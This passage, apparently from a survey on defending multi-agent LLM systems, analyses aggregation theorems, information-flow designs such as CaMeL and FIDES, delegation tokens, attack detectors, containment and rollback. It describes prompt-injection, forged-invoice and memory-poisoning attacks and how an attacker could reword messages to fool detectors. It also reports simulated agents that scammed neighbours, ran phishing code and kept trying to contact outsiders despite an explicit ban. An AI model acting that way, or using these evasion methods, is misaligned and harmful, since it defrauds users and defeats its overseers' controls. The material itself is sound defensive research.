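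### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for SecMAS covers any attack by up to f members, including attacks that nobody has tried. It assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one. For each honest answer and any ε between 0 and 1, the assumption is

Pr[similarity to the correct answer > 1 − ε] > 1 − exp(−ε² / 2σ²).

Here σ is the spread, which is small when honest answers are nearly always close to the correct one. Define

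C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

Then SecMAS picks an answer whose similarity to the correct answer is greater than 1 − C²ε, with probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε² / 2σ²).

The proof starts with the case where every honest answer's similarity to the correct answer is above 1 − ε. Any two honest answers are then fairly similar, so each gets a high score. A hostile answer must match that score to win, and other hostile answers can supply only part of it. The hostile answer must therefore be close to at least one honest answer, which is close to the correct one. C measures how much the distance can grow over these steps.

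For ten agents and f = 2, C = 1 + 2√(6/5) ≈ 3.19 and C² ≈ 10.2. Suppose the company wants a similarity above 0.5 with 95% probability.

- For the similarity, 10.2ε can be at most 0.5, so ε is at most about 0.049.
- For the probability, 10·exp(−ε² / 2σ²) can be at most 0.05, so ε has to be at least about 3.26σ.
- Together, these require a spread σ of at most about 0.015.

That spread is very small. Under the assumption's formula, it means about 95% of honest answers have a similarity above 0.96 to the correct answer. Even then, the company gets a guarantee of only 0.5, and an answer that meets it could still be badly wrong.

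The agents in the experiments were probably not that consistent. Without an attack, the average similarity between the final answer and the correct one was only about 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the theorem's bound, because it measures final answers and the theorem concerns each subtask. But if honest answers to subtasks were also around 0.8, ε would have to be about 0.2, and the theorem would guarantee only a similarity above 1 − 10.2 × 0.2 = −1.04, which is true of any answer because cosine similarity is never below −1.

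The cautious choice of f = 4 weakens the theorem's guarantee further. C rises to 5 and C² to 25, so the spread would have to be about 0.006.

The case for SecMAS therefore depends more on its test results than on its proof. Those results are good and include attacks designed to target SecMAS, but they cover only five attack methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may work when honest answers vary a lot in quality.

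### A similar answer can still be wrong

An embedding captures the general meaning of a text, but in some tasks a tiny detail determines whether an answer is correct. Suppose ten agents each write a payment recommendation, and a hostile one copies the usual wording but swaps two digits of the account number. Its text will be almost as similar to the honest answers as they are to each other, so the group could select it. The targeted attacks in the experiments did not test this case, because the attacker's chosen answers differed substantially from the correct ones.

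The company can avoid this by comparing the critical details exactly. Code can extract the account number, amount and decision from each agent's answer and require most agents to agree on all three. SecMAS is better suited to text in which small differences do not matter, such as a summary of a supplier's complaints.

### When the rules do not apply

Each of these rules depends on somebody knowing who the members are. If an attacker can add agents, any limit on the number of hostile members becomes meaningless. A vendor that supplies three of the five policy checkers under different brand names controls a majority, even if the company using them believes it has five independent suppliers. Signatures don't prevent this, because each of the three checkers has its own valid key.

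The rules also require enough members to stay honest throughout the run, so it is reasonable to assume a small number of hostile members, f, only if the same planted text is unlikely to take over several agents at once.

Members that aren't hostile can also lead the group to a wrong answer. Models often choose the same wrong answer, as the measurements of correlated errors showed, and SecMAS would then pick it because it is the most typical. Using different models helps somewhat. ReMA's success rates fell when Wang and colleagues increased the number of models in the pool from two to eight.

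Finally, the honest members' answers have to converge. A question such as whether a receipt exceeds the hotel limit has one right answer, but a request for ideas to reduce travel costs has many good ones, and the most typical suggestion isn't necessarily the best or the safest. Wang and colleagues wanted to reuse tasks from Kavathekar and colleagues in their experiments, but had to write new ones because those tasks had no single correct answer.

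## How can a design keep untrusted content from gaining authority?

Combining answers helps when several agents can judge the same claim, but not when only one agent reads the mail and its report carries planted text to the payment agent. Designs for that case assume that text will sometimes fool a model, and they limit the harm a fooled model can cause. Their main ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s.

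### What the older principles forbid

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This rules out giving the mail reader the bank credentials. The principle offers less protection with the payment agent, which needs the credentials and may use them because of a false report.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks programs and data by how much their owner trusts them. In the strict version, a program may not change data ranked above it or read data ranked below it. In a looser version, a program may read anything but drops to the rank of the least trusted item it has read. Under either version, a stranger's email could not change the supplier register. But the looser version would also stop the expenses team from working, because the planner would drop to the email's rank when it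 read the mail reader's report, and the payment agent would drop when it read the planner's message.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a solution based on how businesses protect their accounts. Staff change the ledger only through approved procedures, which Clark and Wilson called well-formed transactions, and the company divides each sensitive job between several people. A procedure that takes in unverified data must either turn it into valid data or reject it. For example, a procedure could enter an invoice amount in the ledger after matching it to an order.

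Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries permission to use it. The Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would then have written with the user's permission instead of its own, and a user without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass on. Similarly, a payment agent could be designed without a general power to pay, so that it needs a capability for each payment from someone entitled to authorise it.

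### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. One model plans without ever reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that cannot act. Suppose a finance officer asks a team of agents protected this way to pay today's invoices.

1. The planning model sees the officer's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: open each invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the register, check the policy and pay.
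2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each variable, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

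An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a variable's value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out, but it cannot send instructions to the planning model. An email can also affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch.

For *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not include, so planning first was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the kind of action the attacker wanted, such as sending money, and only the policy checks could stop the attack.

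With CaMeL's checks off, five of 622 completed attacks succeeded. Two of those were in a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a loop with a case for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any action. With the checks on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 67% to 71% when the checks were off.

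CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. When a condition depends on untrusted data, the interpreter updates labels only on the branch that runs. Suppose a variable starts as "approved" and changes to "refused" if text in an invoice fails a check. If the text passes, the variable doesn't change, and its label shows no outside influence even though the invoice determined the outcome. The proofs in *The LLMbda Calculus* rule out this kind of mistake for programs written in the language the paper defines.

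### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planner see some results as it works instead of fixing the whole program in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. For example, a summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is, and only people allowed to read both documents may read the summary.

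FIDES applies Biba's looser rule to the planner's context, but tries to keep that context trusted. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. If the planner opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted.

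Ordinary code then checks each action. For a consequential action, the decision to act must come from a trusted context. If the action sends data out, every recipient must be allowed to read it, a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls permitted flow. The policy can treat each part of an action differently, so a payment could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted description.

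FIDES also lets untrusted text influence the planner through a very narrow channel. For example, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether an email contains an invoice and accept only "yes" or "no". The email's author can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. An answer chosen from eight categories carries at most three bits.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Using hidden variables without policy checks reduced that to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

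| Simulated setting | No protection | Policy checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss caused by the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%.

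The zero result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will use. It could treat all outside data as untrusted, but then more legitimate work would fail the checks.

Much of the loss in completed tasks depends on how finely the policy distinguishes between cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares FIDES's policy with a more detailed one based on where data came from, using the same enforcement software. The more detailed policy raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 33.2% to 62.5%, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. CaMeL's results vary too. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the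 paper's own design completed 59.

### Keeping the labels when agents talk

These designs protect one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a leak in which untrusted data still became an instruction when an orchestrator passed a summary of job applicants to a notification agent.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction, such as "send the provided content to the provided recipient", and a set of named variables with their labels. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction and only the names of the variables. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so a summary of applicants must be sent as a variable, however many times agents have reworded it.

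In AgentDojo tests averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate versions did so when data from one agent became instructions for another. The attacks were fixed, and the newest models already resisted nearly all of them, so multi-CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than the drop from 0.2% to zero.

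The guarantee covers teams arranged as a tree, in which agents communicate only by assigning tasks and returning results. It doesn't cover shared memory, such as the claims record that all four agents on the expenses team read and write. Every field in that record would also need a label that the agents cannot change. The current software also inherits CaMeL's tracking gap.

Other designs label or filter the traffic itself. In *SAFEFLOW* (2025), every agent and data item has a rank. An agent may read only items at or below its own rank and write only to items at or above it. These are the classic rules for keeping secrets, and they protect integrity only if a higher rank means less trusted. If the most trusted items ranked highest, the write rule would let the mail reader write to the register.

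*Maris* (2025) puts a reference monitor, software that checks traffic, in front of every tool call and message recipient. The monitor can deliver a patient's record to the agent that contacts patients but block it from reaching an epidemiology agent. Yang and colleagues note that this works only if all the relevant traffic passes through the monitors.

A design also needs a way to assign the labels. Code can do this reliably when the source is clear, such as an incoming email. A different system with almost the same name, *SafeFlow* (2026), has a language model mark the sensitive parts of a request, and ordinary code then tracks those marks through the team's work. If the model mislabels something, the code carries the wrong label through the rest of the work.

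### Authority that only shrinks

Labels show where data came from. A team also needs to record what each agent may do, because an orchestrator that can delegate all its permissions can give them to the wrong agent.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes authority as four sets: the resources R an agent may touch, the actions A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the models computes

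S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂),

where S₁ is the delegating agent's authority and S₂ is what the receiving agent's role allows. The receiving agent gets only the permissions that appear in both, and all the prohibitions that appear in either. If the finance officer authorises the team to read invoices and pay registered suppliers, no agent further down can edit the register. A planner that believes a false error message can still order the change, but the software will block it.

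The forbidden combinations deal with agents whose powers are harmless separately. For example, a rule can stop a session that has read confidential files from sending anything outside the company. Muruaga proves that a list of such rules prevents every forbidden outcome if it includes at least one pair of actions necessary for each outcome. The condition is demanding. In a test with 544 attempts to steal data, the full list stopped all of them, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. The record of past actions also covers only one session, so an attacker could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

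Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had already taken over the model. The success rate of attempts to send out data or money fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four AgentDojo settings. Across all kinds of attack, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of the 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task, such as changing a scheduled payment, and rules about types of action cannot distinguish the two.

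A delegation token lets a service check the limits on an agent's authority even when the service does not know the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user signs a token that identifies the user and the agent, lists the agent's permissions and gives an expiry date. *SentinelAgent* (2026) extends this to a chain of tokens that starts with a person. Each token's recipient issues the next token, which contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can replace a token unnoticed.

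Macaroons, an older kind of token, show how to make authority shrink without asking the issuer each time. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where HMAC is a function that nobody can run backwards. To add a restriction cᵢ, such as "only supplier 212", the holder computes

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

and passes on the restrictions and the newest code. The issuer can recompute the whole sequence from K to check the token. The recipient can add another restriction but cannot remove one, because that would require an earlier code. *AIP* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers proposed macaroon-based tokens for agents without releasing a protocol, and it defines its own format for chains of delegation.

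Agentic JWT and HDP tokens differ in what they protect. According to *HDP* (2026), Agentic JWT ties each action to the intent a user has authenticated, which limits the actions that injected instructions can trigger. HDP's own tokens record which person authorised a task and which agents passed it on, but do not enforce permissions. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable chain of delegation, so a company would have to get its vendors to agree on one.

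The timing of permission decisions also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that receives its capabilities from a trusted policy before it reads any untrusted content. If the planner instead chose permissions after reading that content, an attacker could influence how much authority the agent received.

### Isolating the agents that read

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey failures by where separation first breaks down: between the agent and its user, its tools, the software that carries out its actions, other agents, or the outside environment. They want a message from one agent to another to remain a limited contribution, not become a control signal. They suggest that separate memories and privileges may be more durable than filters that look for bad prompts.

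For the expenses team, this could mean starting a fresh copy of the mail reader for each email and deleting it afterwards. The copy would have no network access and no long-term memory, and it could only fill in a form with a supplier name, an invoice number, an amount and a purpose. A hostile email could not then affect how the team reads the next one. The mail reader could no longer notice that two emails contain the same invoice, but ordinary code can compare invoice numbers.

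### The forged invoice again

Suppose the company combines these measures. The planner writes its program before anyone opens the mail. Code labels everything from an email as outside data. The payment software accepts only account numbers from the register. The team's token for the day allows payments of up to $5,000 to registered suppliers but no changes to the register.

| What the attacker sends | What happens |
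|---|---|
| An invoice with a thief's account number | The number's label shows that it came from an email, so the payment software rejects it |
| A false error message asking for a new account in the register | The form has no field for the message, and the token does not allow the change |
| Text claiming that the finance director approved the account | Code sets the label according to the source, so the claim does not change it |
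| An invoice from a registered supplier for 16 hours of work instead of 10 | The team may pay it |

In the last case, the account is registered, the amount is below the limit and the user wants the team to pay invoices. A rule against outside amounts would also block honest suppliers, because the amount has to come from the invoice. Labels record where a number came from but cannot show whether it is true.

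The same weakness appears in experiments. An agent that Garby, Gordon and Sands built in their own language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following a file, which the attacker had replaced with a false payment request. An attack of the same kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, but its developers considered it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop.

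Clark and Wilson's approach can reduce the loss. Before paying, a procedure could compare the invoice with an order that one employee placed and a record of hours that another confirmed. If the order allows at most 12 hours at $100 each, the supplier can overcharge by $200 instead of $600, and checking the record of hours may reveal even that. To get past these checks, the supplier would have to mislead or bribe an employee, which rules about labels can't prevent.

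The policy checker is exposed in a different way. It reads the purpose of the claim, which a stranger wrote, and answers "approve" or "refuse". Although that answer is only one bit, it determines whether the company pays the claim. Restricting an output to a few possible values is safe only if the company can tolerate an attacker choosing among them.

### Do four kinds of integrity suffice?

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that developers keep adding defences without defining what a secure agent is. They propose a four-part definition, and a secure agent must meet all four parts.

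- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the places that its source and sensitivity allow.
- Judgement integrity: irrelevant manipulation does not change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: every tool does what its description states and nothing else.

For judgement, let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If an attacker adds something δ that would not change a correct reader's answer, such as praise for the supplier, then the decision must stay the same:

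J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

They argue that the definition's four parts are enough by going through the stages of an agent's work. At each step, the agent reasons, prepares an action or runs a tool. An attacker can corrupt the reasoning, make the agent choose the wrong action, put the wrong data into the right action, or supply a tool that misbehaves. Each part of the definition rules out one of these attacks.

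None of the 11 defences they assessed covers all four. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity, which looks generous given its tracking gap, but with neither of the other two. They consider judgement the hardest to protect because the agent has to read the untrusted material to decide. For example, a company can keep an email away from the planner, but the agent that judges whether the claim is reasonable has to read it.

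The definition also doesn't cover the inflated invoice. The number of hours billed is relevant to the decision, and changing it from 10 to 16 would also mislead a careful reader who had only the invoice, so the team could satisfy all four conditions and still overpay.

These conditions leave further gaps when applied to a group of agents. If "authenticated user" means whoever assigned the task, the notification agent that leaked the applicants' data was following its user. The condition helps only if the user is the person at the start of the chain, which requires labels that survive every handover between agents. It is also unclear which condition a hostile policy checker violates. Tool integrity comes closest, but a checker that approves a forged claim is doing what its description allows.

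Qu and colleagues' definition is a useful checklist for each agent, but they argue that it is sufficient by tracing a single agent from request to action. Its four conditions do not cover votes or combined powers, so a team also needs a bound on how many faulty agents its joint decisions can tolerate and limits on which powers its agents can combine.

### What the company gives up

A plan written in advance cannot handle events that its author did not anticipate. If a supplier asks to split a payment, a program without a branch for split payments will fail or ignore the request. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions after seeing the data. Fixed plans can also introduce ordinary errors. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for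 nearby dates instead. The plan then continued without accounting for the substitution.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning in advance, and protecting the messages between agents adds little.

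Someone also has to write the policies. For AgentDojo's 13 banking tools, Muruaga needed six types of action, five forbidden pairs and three longer forbidden sequences. That much work is manageable for the expenses team, whose tools rarely change. Qu and colleagues doubt that writing policies is practical where users install many tools from strangers, because each new tool needs its own rules.

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, a company can let a person approve it. Muruaga's design lowered task completion by 13.9 points without approvals and by 8.6 points with them, but the approvals were simulated. Costa and colleagues warn that real people get tired of confirming requests and that attackers can deceive them. If the finance officer receives 40 requests a day over 250 working days, and one forged claim arrives each year, the officer has to find one bad request among 10,000.

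Approvals are more useful if the team seldom asks for them. The company could reserve them for steps that turn outside data into trusted data, such as adding a bank account to the register. The officer should see the account number and its source as the software recorded them, not an agent's explanation. The officer should also phone the supplier on a number the company already had. In Muruaga's design, each approval works once and only for the exact action and details the person saw, so an attacker cannot get a harmless payment approved and then change the account.

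## How are attacks noticed, contained and undone?

The forged-invoice defences stop payments to a thief's account, but a registered supplier can still inflate an invoice. A company therefore has to plan how to notice attacks that get through (detection), stop them from spreading and doing more damage (containment), and remove what they leave behind (recovery).

Yang and colleagues ask five questions about any defence: which attack path it blocks, what it can observe, where it intervenes, what it must trust, and what it can repair afterwards.

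### Agents that recognised the attack

In summer 2026 Emergence AI, a New York start-up that builds AI agents, ran eight simulated towns with ten agents each. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the towns began in the same state and differed only in the models that ran the agents. Starting on the fourth day, the researchers sent phishing messages in three waves. Messages in the first two waves linked to a page that offered free credits and code to run, while those in the third contained the code.

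Most towns ran for 16 days. Inc. Russia reports that only seven faced the attack, because the one running on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy. In all seven, agents recognised the threat and warned the others, but some kept using the hostile material. In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one agent correctly named the attack within minutes and later copied the attacker's style to trick its neighbours out of money. Another ran the code to raise its own bank balance. The town's money ended up in accounts the attacker had specified.

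Emergence AI ran each town only once, in an environment designed to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often this would happen. The company also sells services based on its conclusion that protection belongs in the software around the agents. Still, the towns are a clear example of detection without containment, because the agents' warnings did not block the link, the code or the transfers.

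### Finding the agents that spread an attack

An agent that sees only its own conversations cannot tell that three other agents are coordinating. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore proposes separate monitoring agents that read the whole group's traffic and can block a message or refer it to a person.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, use a small neural network as the monitor. It works in four steps after each round of messages:

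1. An embedding model converts the messages into one embedding for each agent and one for each link between agents.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's embedding using those of the agents that wrote to it. Repeating this step brings in information from agents further away.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. Before the next round, software cuts the outgoing links of every agent the classifier flags.

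The researchers trained the network on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. They measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star, that share began at 25% on commonsense questions. After three rounds it was 74% without the defence and 29% with it. A version trained on groups of eight reduced the share from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

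When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku received hostile tool outputs, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example, 25% misbehaved with it and 17% without it. This may be because its detector was trained on conversations from GPT-4o mini, although the detector worked well on other models in many of the tests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker will have compromised some agents before G-Safeguard reacts, because it works from messages that agents have already sent. If the payment agent is one of them, it may already have sent the money.

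### Checking a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a message's effect before the recipient reads it. Running all the agents to find out would be slow, so it uses a graph neural network as a rough substitute. The network starts with each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages, adds the new message to the recipient's state, and estimates how the effect would spread. Each layer represents one round of communication.

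A second network, trained only on ordinary traffic, then tries to reconstruct the predicted state of the group. It should do this well for familiar patterns and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. This method needs no examples of attacks. The threshold for an alarm is

τ = m + 1.4826 × k × MAD,

where m is the median error on ordinary traffic and MAD is the median distance of those errors from m. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, and k, normally 3, sets the sensitivity. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the whole group or for any one agent exceeds its threshold. It blocks flagged messages that come from outside, and asks the sender to write flagged internal messages again.

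Shi and colleagues tested both defences on groups of eight agents running on GPT-4o mini. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four topologies.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Hostile tool output | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered on the way | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

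SAIGuard's advantage is largest for poisoned memory and very small for prompt injection. Asking an agent to rewrite its message makes sense when the agent is honest and somebody has altered the message, but a hostile agent could send another hostile message.

The main results for both systems come from standard attacks, in which no attacker knew about the detector and tried to evade it. This is a serious gap because an attacker could practise on a private copy of the team, as ReMA did against aggregation rules, and reword a message until the detector's score looked normal. A hostile member that misleads with true statements might not need to practise, since its messages may already look ordinary.

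These are the answers to the five questions for both systems:

| Question | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Further messages from flagged agents | Messages with an unusual predicted effect |
| What must it observe? | All messages and who receives them | The same, plus each agent's role, memory and tools |
| Where does it act? | Between rounds | Before delivery |
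| What does it trust? | Complete logs and representative examples of attacks | Complete logs, clean training traffic and, for rewrites, the sender |
| What can it repair? | Nothing that agents have already stored or done | Only the flagged message |

SAIGuard would need to inspect the policy checker's memory, which the checker's outside vendor may not allow. Blocking messages can also leave another path open. In the expenses team, a hijacked mail reader blocked from messaging the planner could still write to the claims record, which every agent reads.

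### Containment and the cost of false alarms

Quarantine cuts an agent off from messages, tools and shared memory. Cutting links between agents is milder and may not be enough. G-Safeguard cuts only outgoing links, so a flagged payment agent could still receive instructions and make payments. Either measure makes an infection more likely to die out, because infected agents reach fewer others.

Telling agents to stop is less dependable. In the town running on Claude Opus 4.8, the agents decided, without prompting from an attacker, to contact people outside the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, they kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers blocked the means of contact, the agents took a "vow of silence" and their messages to each other fell by about 81%, even though they had been told to keep working. The block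 contained the agents but disrupted the town's ordinary work.

Agents that can start new agents also need a cap on their total number. Without one, if each agent may start three others, a single compromised agent can have 39 descendants after three generations. The software should also record which agent started which, so that an operator can quarantine a compromised agent and all its descendants at once. There is little evidence on how well such limits work, since nearly all the evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed kept the group's membership fixed.

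A quarantine can also hit the wrong agent. If SAIGuard's errors were independent and followed a normal distribution, each score would exceed its threshold by chance 0.135% of the time. A group of eight has nine scores, one per agent and one for the whole group, so the share of honest messages flagged would be

1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁹ ≈ 1.2%.

With 80 agents and 81 scores, the false-alarm rate would be about 10%. Real errors won't fit these assumptions exactly, but checking more agents against the same threshold makes a false alarm more likely. If the expenses team exchanges 10,000 honest messages for every hostile one, a 1.2% rate means 120 false alarms for each real attack. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were malicious, but attacks were presumably far more common in that test than they would be in an office.

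The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Rewriting a message takes a little time, but isolating the planner stops the whole team because every message passes through it. An attacker could exploit isolation by making an honest checker look suspicious. Shi and colleagues argue that isolating agents reduces the quality of a team's work. In their tests, average accuracy was 63.8% with no defence, 79.5% with G-Safeguard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. All these teams were under attack, so the figures don't show how much isolation reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

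A company could respond in stages, holding a suspicious payment for an hour while it investigates and quarantining an agent only on stronger evidence. Jing and colleagues point out that containing a failure is difficult without knowing which agent, message and step caused it.

### What remains after the bad agent is gone

Suppose the company discovers that an invoice hijacked its mail reader, and shuts that agent down. Several things may remain:

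- Other agents' memories may contain the planted text.
- The planner's summaries may repeat it in different words.
- Files may contain a false account number or hostile code.
- Credentials that the mail reader copied or passed on may still work.
- Another agent may still be carrying out a task that the mail reader requested.
- Agents started during the attack may have inherited its instructions or permissions.

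None of Emergence AI's towns removed the traces of the phishing attack. In the town running on Mistral Medium 3.5, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the campaign ended. Qubit reports that the agent found the address in an old message, while Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes it as one the agents had remembered. The page was offline by then, so the attempt did no harm, but a check immediately after the attack could easily have missed the danger.

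Hostile text gets into an agent's memory easily. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested 16 attacks, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on agents with no active defence. The agents saved the hostile text in 98% of cases on average. In a later, harmless conversation, the stored text took effect about 60% of the time.

Correcting a false claim may not help much. On the tenth day, Emergence AI's researchers showed the agents a fake memo about a law that would shut down their world. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, agents in that town still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the refutation. The false claim and its correction both circulated, and nothing made the agents prefer the correction.

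### What a rollback needs

The simplest way to undo an attack is to restore an earlier copy of the team's memory. This requires versioned memory, which keeps old values instead of overwriting them. If the hostile invoice arrived on Monday morning and the company noticed on Wednesday, after the team had processed 300 honest claims, restoring a copy from before it arrived would remove the planted text but also erase the record of those claims. The team might then pay them again, since restoring its memory does not reverse payments. The bank's own list of payments therefore has to stay outside the rollback.

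A more selective repair needs lineage, a record of which inputs each stored item came from. Software can follow this record from the hostile invoice to the claims entry, the planner's summary and any change to the supplier register. It can then delete the false entry and rebuild the summary from the remaining emails. But if the planner works in one long conversation, everything it writes after reading the mail reader's report may depend on that report. The selective repair then covers nearly as much as a full restore. Using a fresh mail reader for each email also helps limit the repair, because each copy's output depends on only one message.

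The company must also be able to withdraw authority. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. For those services, the company needs tokens that expire quickly or a list of cancelled tokens that every service checks. Cancelling a token must also cancel any tokens that agents derived from it. Yang and colleagues warn that authority and data that have already spread may remain after revocation.

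There is little evidence that any of this works for teams of agents. Yang and colleagues list "self-healing" memory architectures as a defence for stored information, but do not report how much poisoned memory these repair. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Jing and colleagues consider rollback much harder in a group than in a single agent once shared memory and topology are involved.

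Some effects can't be undone. The company can ask the bank to recall a payment, but it can't make an outsider forget leaked data. This is a good reason to delay irreversible actions until the detector has finished its checks.

The last step is to verify that the repair worked. For the expenses team, that means comparing every account in the register with details confirmed outside the system, and searching every memory and file for the attacker's text. The search may miss a reworded copy, so the company should also block the attacker's address in the network software. That block still works if an agent finds the link two days later.

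## What would show that a system is robust?

After an attack, a company can verify a repair because it has some idea of what the attacker changed. It is harder to show that the expenses team would withstand a future attack. A vendor could advertise the team as "99% secure against prompt injection", but a buyer could not check this without knowing what the team protects, from whom, and what result would prove the vendor wrong.

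### What a claim must state

A claim of robustness is testable only if it states the protected property, the fault bound f, the tolerance, and the attacker's powers, including what the attacker knows about the defences. It must also name the trusted parts, meaning the components and people assumed to work properly, such as the payment software and the staff who edit the register. Yang and colleagues also want threat models to track changes in membership, message routes and permissions during a run.

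The property must also specify who may influence what. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, distinguishes bystanders from participants. A bystander, such as the sender of an unrelated email, has no legitimate role in the task. A participant does, so their influence on the agent counts as an attack only if it exceeds their authority. For example, a job candidate may describe their skills but may not tell the agent to hire them.

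By this rule, an invoice is an attack if it changes another supplier's account number but not if it inflates the amount, because suppliers set their own amounts. A robustness claim should therefore also list what it does not cover.

### Proof

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. It works best for properties that ordinary code enforces. For example, an engineer can prove that every payment must go through the register check, whatever the agents write.

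Proofs about language models need assumptions that are harder to check. The SecMAS theorem, for instance, assumes that honest answers resemble the correct one far more closely than they probably do. Software can also differ from the design in the proof, so it still needs testing.

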